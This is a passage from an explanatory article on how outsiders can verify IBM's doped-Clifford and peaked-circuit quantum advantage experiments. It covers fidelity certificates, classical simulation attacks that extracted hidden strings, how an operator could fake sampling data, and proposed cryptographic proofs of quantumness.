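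After this correction, the score is almost exactly at the minimum, so it cannot show that the fidelity was above 0.284 rather than, say, 0.26. But it is good evidence that the method did not seriously fail. If the fidelity had been half the stated minimum, the score should have been about 0.17, more than six standard errors below the score Manabe and colleagues found.

This was the first test of the method with every T gate included; Martiel and colleagues' own tests had used at most 75. IBM had warned in its blog post that such a test could require too much computation for the largest circuits. The researchers published their strings and the minimum of 0.284 before anyone had the exact probabilities, so they could not have adjusted the minimum to fit the score.

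As with Google's 2019 circuit, the test became possible only once classical computers could simulate the circuit. The result also supports the minimum for circuits that nobody can simulate, because that minimum relies on the same argument. The support is weaker for circuits whose noise, checks or T-gate placement differ from the first circuit's.

### Why a ring blocks this method

The sweep along the row starts at the first qubit because it has a neighbour on only one side. In a ring, any block of neighbouring qubits borders the rest of the ring at both ends, so the table has to include the histories at both borders. For a circuit with 70 layers, the table then has about 2³⁵ × 2³⁵, or 2⁷⁰, entries, which is no improvement on storing the full state of 70 qubits.

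Cutting the ring open solves the memory problem, but the program then has to run the sweep once for each combination of the 35 bits at the cut, about 34 billion times.

Joining the ends of the row to form a ring takes few extra gates. The two end qubits need a CZ gate between them only in every second layer, when they would otherwise be idle, so a 70-layer circuit would need 35 CZ gates in addition to its 2,415. Manabe and colleagues suggested that the extra connection might also help with error detection, because Pauli operators traced back through the circuit could reach more places. However, the chip must have a suitable ring, and every connection in it must be good enough.

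Martiel and colleagues adopted this design for the revised circuit. The theory behind the fidelity bound still applied because it does not depend on whether the qubits form a row or a ring. Manabe and colleagues' method would need 69 billion sweeps for the revised circuit, which would take a cluster of 1,024 GPUs more than 500 years.

### Which designs resist the method

In the August paper, Manabe and colleagues also examined how other changes would affect the simulation. They asked for which circuits a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs could calculate a single amplitude within a day. The cluster has about 80 terabytes of memory, enough for a table with 2⁴³ entries. The table below gives their results for wide circuits and the size of the largest table for 70 qubits and 70 layers.

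| Design | Deepest circuit within a day | Entries in the largest table |
|---|---|---|
| Open row with CZ gates | 86 layers | 2³⁵ |
| Ring with CZ gates | about 53 layers | 2⁷⁰, or 2³⁵ if cut open |
| Open row with general two-qubit gates | 44 layers | 2⁶⁹ |

For the open row, simulation abruptly becomes impractical at 87 layers, because the largest table no longer fits into the cluster's memory and the program has to split the calculation into smaller parts. Even in the most favourable case, with 44 qubits, this would produce 262,144 parts and take about 739 days. Seventeen more layers would thus have protected the first circuit from this method too. But they would have added nearly 600 CZ gates, increasing their number by about a quarter and causing more errors and discarded runs. Manabe and colleagues also point out that nobody knows whether deeper circuits would still have good checks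 and enough places for T gates.

Replacing CZ with a general two-qubit gate would have a similar effect to closing the ring. The formula for CZ above has two terms, whereas a general gate needs four. Each gate would then pass on one of four values, which would double the exponent. However, a general gate is not a Clifford gate, so the error checks would stop working. Some Clifford gates also have four terms, but a machine that cannot perform them directly has to build each one from several of its own gates.

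A circuit designer has to consider each kind of simulation separately. These limits apply only to methods that ignore the difference between Clifford and non-Clifford gates. The revised circuit, with 73 layers, is well beyond the limit for rings, but K. Renaud's program later simulated it.

### How independent the check was

Manabe, Gu and Pan are now co-authors of the revised paper, whose supplement describes their calculation as an "independent validation" of the first experiment. This description is reasonable for the first circuit. Their August paper lists only these three as authors and acknowledges funding from Singapore, not from IBM. They worked from the published circuit and strings, and they released their amplitudes and order of calculation. Anyone with a similar machine can recalculate a few of the probabilities in minutes.

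They also had little reason to favor a high score. Their main result was that the circuit is easy to simulate, and a low score would have made their paper more striking.

They co-authored the paper, so they share responsibility for its claims about the revised circuit, including the judgement that current algorithms could not feasibly simulate it. Their later finding that this circuit resists tensor networks is expert evidence, but no longer an outside opinion. Renaud, who is not a co-author, carried out the outside test.

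## What an outsider can and cannot verify

Outsiders could check the strings from the first two circuits because classical computers turned out to be able to simulate them. Nobody has yet simulated the third circuit, which IBM's researchers posted in November, so outsiders can judge whether the machine ran it correctly only from the researchers' own data.

Martiel and colleagues call their certificate device-dependent because it relies on assumptions about the machine, such as equal noise in the reference and doped circuits. Device-independent verification uses only the output. They describe it as making no quantum assumptions and proving that "a quantum computer was used in the first place". There is no efficient test of this kind for random circuits.

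In the device-independent ideal that Hangleiter describes, a verifier with an ordinary computer sends a specially designed circuit to a remote quantum computer and tests the strings it returns. If only a quantum computer could have passed the test, the verifier does not need to trust the operator. Such a test might also certify that the strings are genuinely random, which would be a first practical use.

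### What the published data allow

Martiel and colleagues have put their circuits and data in Zenodo, a public archive, and released their program for finding checks and modelling noise. In principle, an outsider can use these to:

- work out the reference circuit's stabilizers and recalculate its fidelity of 0.38 from the measurement results
- count the runs that passed the checks and compare the syndromes of the different versions
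- confirm that every T gate commutes with every check
- repeat the simulation of harmless faults with other noise models

Repeating the simulation is especially useful, because a sceptic can try correlated errors and see whether the published loss of 0.010 grows.

The check circuits for the first circuit are public, but Qiu and colleagues report that they could not reconstruct those for the revised and third circuits from the public data. An outsider also cannot determine the checks from the positions of the T gates, because Qiu and colleagues found different sets of valid checks that fit the same T gates. Without the check circuits, an outsider can recalculate the reference circuit's fidelity but cannot verify the deduction for harmless faults.

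Outsiders can find mistakes in the analysis by recalculating the results from the archived numbers, but recalculation cannot show that the researchers ran the circuits in random order or that the numbers came from a quantum computer.

### How someone could fake the evidence

A laptop can simulate the reference circuit, which makes the circuit useful but also makes its data easy to fabricate. A program can simulate the circuit millions of times, inserting random errors at realistic rates and recording the check results and output string each time. When choosing their checks, Martiel and colleagues simulated five times as many runs for each one as they later used to measure the fidelity. With a CZ error rate of 0.18% and plausible values for the other noise, their simulations agree well with the experiment. A forger could therefore produce a convincing fidelity and acceptance rate without a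 quantum computer.

The doped circuit's syndromes would be just as easy to fake, since they should occur with the same frequencies as the reference circuit's. Only the output strings depend on the T gates. As long as nobody could calculate the probabilities of those strings, a forger could have published 1,389 random strings.

K. Renaud's calculation would have exposed this forgery for the revised circuit, because random strings would have had a cross-entropy score of about 0 instead of 0.390. The first circuit's strings had passed a similar test in August. To fake these scores, IBM's researchers would have needed a secret, fast classical simulation before anyone had published one. That is far-fetched, so the scores are good evidence that the quantum computer ran both circuits. A score of 0.390 would be weaker evidence today, because anyone with eight suitable GPUs can now produce better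 strings for the revised circuit.

For the third circuit, nobody could currently tell if random strings had replaced the machine's output.

The operator can tell the reference circuits from the doped ones even if an outsider sends them in random order, because the instructions for each run include the angle of every rotation and so show which runs have T gates. A dishonest operator could run or simulate the Clifford reference circuits correctly and return random strings for the doped ones.

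Hangleiter likewise warns that samples which pass tests of this kind are easy to fake, so the experimenter must be trusted. The method suits people who accept that the experiment took place as described, such as the experimenters themselves or a customer with no reason to suspect the operator. They can use it to check that noise has not ruined the computation, but it does not protect against fraud.

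### Measuring the hard state directly

A trapped-ion experiment avoided one of these assumptions by not using a reference circuit. In *Verifiable measurement-based quantum random sampling with trapped ions* (2023), Ringbauer, Hinsche and colleagues prepared cluster states, which are graph states whose qubits form a rectangular grid. They rotated each qubit about the Z axis by a random multiple of 45 degrees, then measured all the qubits along the X axis. There is strong theoretical evidence that classical computers cannot efficiently reproduce the resulting strings for large grids.

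The random rotations play the same role as the T gates in a doped circuit, but they come after all the entangling gates, so each affects only its own qubit. A stabilizer of a cluster state has an X on one qubit and a Z on each of its neighbours. The rotations leave the Zs unchanged and turn the X measurement into one along another axis in the XY plane, which the machine can perform directly. Ringbauer and colleagues could therefore use direct fidelity estimation on the same state they sampled from, which Martiel and colleagues could not do for their hard circuit.

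As with the reference circuit, the measurement requires no assumptions about gate noise, and larger grids do not need more runs. It does require trust in the single-qubit measurements, and trust that the machine prepares the same state for testing as for sampling. An operator who only reports numbers could still invent them. A sceptic could prevent this by measuring the qubits with their own equipment.

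The main drawback is the number of qubits required. Matching a circuit with n qubits and m layers takes a grid of about n × m qubits. Ringbauer and colleagues reduced the number of ions by measuring one row of the grid, resetting its ions and reusing them for a later row. In principle, n + 1 ions are enough, and they demonstrated this by preparing a 2 × 3 grid with four ions. Their largest grid was 4 × 4, which is easy to simulate, so they were testing the verification method and did not claim quantum advantage.

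They also used the fidelity, F, to calculate a limit on the total-variation distance between the actual and correct probabilities of the output strings. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no strings in common, and it is at most √(1 − F). For the revised circuit's minimum fidelity of 0.349, the limit is 0.81, which is a weak guarantee about the strings. In the trapped-ion experiment, the actual distances were well below the limit.

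IBM's researchers had applied a similar principle on a larger scale in the 70-qubit graph-state experiment without T gates. They measured a fidelity of 0.37(2) for the state just before the final rotations. Qiu and colleagues have a classical method for sampling that state that needs 256 gibibytes of memory and would need about a thousand times as much for 90 qubits. They expect it to become impractical between 80 and 90 qubits. Unless someone finds a better algorithm, a slightly larger version of this simpler experiment could be hard to simulate, yet easier to verify than a doped circuit.

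### Hiding a likely answer in the circuit

A verifier who does not want to trust the operator at all needs a circuit whose output contains something recognisable. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) names factoring as the most obvious candidate and peaked circuits as a nearer-term alternative, since factoring requires a fault-tolerant machine.

*On verifiable quantum advantage with peaked circuit sampling* (Aaronson and Zhang, 2024) proposed using peaked circuits. A circuit is δ-peaked if one output string has a probability of at least δ, while the circuit otherwise looks random. Someone who knows the string can send the circuit to an operator and check whether the string appears in the output. A noisy machine can pass too, because the string doesn't have to appear often to distinguish the output from random guesses. For 56 qubits, the chance that 2,000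 random guesses include it is about 3 in 100 trillion.

The verifier has to trust that no classical computer can find the string, but does not have to trust the operator or know anything about the noise. Such a circuit is hard to construct. Random circuits almost never have a peak, so Aaronson and Zhang added more layers of gates and had a computer adjust them to make one string more likely. With 12 qubits and 40 random layers, ten extra layers gave that string an average probability of about 0.2. This probability shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. For 50 qubits, with 50 random layers and 25 extra ones, they extrapolated a probability of about 0.0005, so even a perfect machine would return the string only about once in 2,000 runs.

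Adjusting the extra layers also requires simulating the circuit, so this procedure cannot produce a circuit that is too hard to simulate. Using few layers does not help, because *Classical simulation of peaked shallow quantum circuits* (2023) gives an algorithm for simulating such circuits and reports tests of it with about 50 qubits.

Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits*, made peaked circuits much deeper by inserting a long block of gates, followed by its inverse, into a shallow one. The block and its inverse cancel out, which preserves the peak. To disguise the block, they replaced groups of gates with others that had almost the same effect, and swapped qubits throughout the circuit.

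Gharibyan and colleagues ran the circuits on Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2 processor. One circuit, with 1,917 two-qubit gates, would ideally return its hidden string in about 10% of runs. The machine returned it in 17 of 2,000, about a twelfth of the ideal rate, presumably because of noise, but far more often than chance would. The 2,000 runs took less than two hours in total. The classical methods they tried worked only up to about 700 gates, and they estimated that their largest circuits would take years on a leading supercomputer. They had no proof that these circuits were hard, so they called the advantage "heuristic" and invited others to find the strings classically.

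### How the hidden string came out

Kremer and Dupuis (2026), both at IBM, found the string of the 1,917-gate circuit in 4,059 seconds (68 minutes) on one GPU, as reported in *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits*. Their program starts in the middle of the circuit, where the inserted block meets its inverse, and works outwards in both directions. It merges the gates into a matrix product operator, a compressed description of an operation, similar to a matrix product state. Gates from the two sides largely cancel, which should keep the description small.

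Gharibyan and colleagues had tried a similar attack and found that it failed because the hidden swaps made the description grow too quickly. When the description becomes too large, Kremer and Dupuis's program pauses and tries swapping neighbouring qubits. It keeps the swaps that make the description smaller and relabels the remaining gates to match. In 1,000 samples from the finished simulation, the hidden string appeared about 110 times, and every other string appeared fewer than 20 times.

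The attack depends on the circuit having two halves that cancel, so it would fail on peaked circuits built another way. For this design, disguising the halves better may only slow the attack, because the cancellation that lets a deep circuit have a known peak also gives a classical program a shortcut. Doped Clifford circuits have a related problem, since their checks leave few places for the early T gates that would make them harder to simulate.

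A correct answer shows that someone found the string, but not how they found it. The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* page lists three solutions to a later peaked circuit with 49 qubits. IBM solved it with the IBM Boston processor in 633 seconds, plus 197 seconds of classical processing. BlueQubit, the company behind the H2 experiment, solved it classically in 2,400 seconds on one GPU, and IBM did so in 38 seconds. All three answers score 100%, so a reader cannot tell from the scores which one used a quantum computer.

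### Safer ways to hide a secret

*Peaked quantum advantage using error correction* (Deshpande, Fefferman and colleagues, 2025) proposed Hidden Code Sampling, which instead gets its peaks from the structure of a quantum error-correcting code. These peaks are conditional, meaning that once part of the output is known, some values of the rest are much more likely than others. Three of the paper's five authors, Abhinav Deshpande, Bill Fefferman and Soumik Ghosh, also worked on doped Clifford sampling.

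Deshpande and colleagues showed that checking the output takes far less time than simulating the whole circuit. They also proved that no efficient classical program can sample exactly from these circuits unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. For typical circuits, a verifier still has to rely on a conjecture. The scheme needs circuits closely related to those of fault-tolerant quantum computing, so it is more demanding than running gates directly on physical qubits. Kremer and Dupuis consider the scheme promising because its difficulty comes from a hard problem about random codes rather than from disguising the circuit.

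Qiu and colleagues note that the first scheme to hide a secret in circuits of commuting gates failed when someone extracted the secret with a classical computer.

Cryptographic proofs of quantumness provide stronger evidence, because a machine can pass only if it is quantum or can break a well-studied form of encryption. According to Hangleiter, these tests need about as many qubits and operations as factoring, which means thousands of error-corrected qubits and billions of operations for cryptographically relevant problems. Hangleiter hopes that a less demanding test of this kind will run on machines with about 100 error-corrected qubits and up to a million operations, but nobody has yet found one that is both small enough and secure.

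### The two other results announced in July

Neither of the two other results in IBM's 30 July announcement had an exact classical answer to compare with. Qedma, BlueQubit and the Japanese research institute RIKEN used error mitigation, which combines the results of many noisy runs to estimate what a noiseless machine would have given, and they validated the mitigation techniques. Algorithmiq validated the process of the computation instead of its final answer.

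These cross-checks can reveal errors in the machine or the analysis. But like the fidelity of a reference circuit, they use data that the experimenters supply, so they are not device-independent verification.

### What other scientists have said

Fefferman described the purpose of doped Clifford sampling more cautiously than IBM did in its announcement. In the University of Chicago's article, he called verification one of the biggest challenges in establishing quantum advantage and presented the experiment as "increasing confidence that the quantum computer is solving a computationally hard problem".

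Zhongpu Qiu, Yuqi Qing, Jielan Li and Hongxia Hao, who sampled the revised circuit classically, see real value in the certificate because it could provide a measure of quality that does not require simulating the hard circuit, which random circuit sampling lacks. They held their own strings to a similar standard, certifying a fidelity instead of reporting only a score. But they criticize the hardness claim. They recommend judging future circuits by the number of independent early T gates and by the early entanglement, both of which a designer can calculate before running the experiment.

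Hangleiter has ties to the project as a co-author of Hidden Code Sampling, and Martiel and colleagues thank Hangleiter for helpful conversations. Hangleiter counts their work among the first experiments at the scale of quantum advantage to use a circuit's symmetries for verification, and considers the approach feasible and worthwhile. Hangleiter sees this approach as an intermediate goal for the field, for settings where people can make reasonable assumptions about the experiment. The eventual goal is a test for someone who has only remote access to the machine and suspects its operator of cheating.
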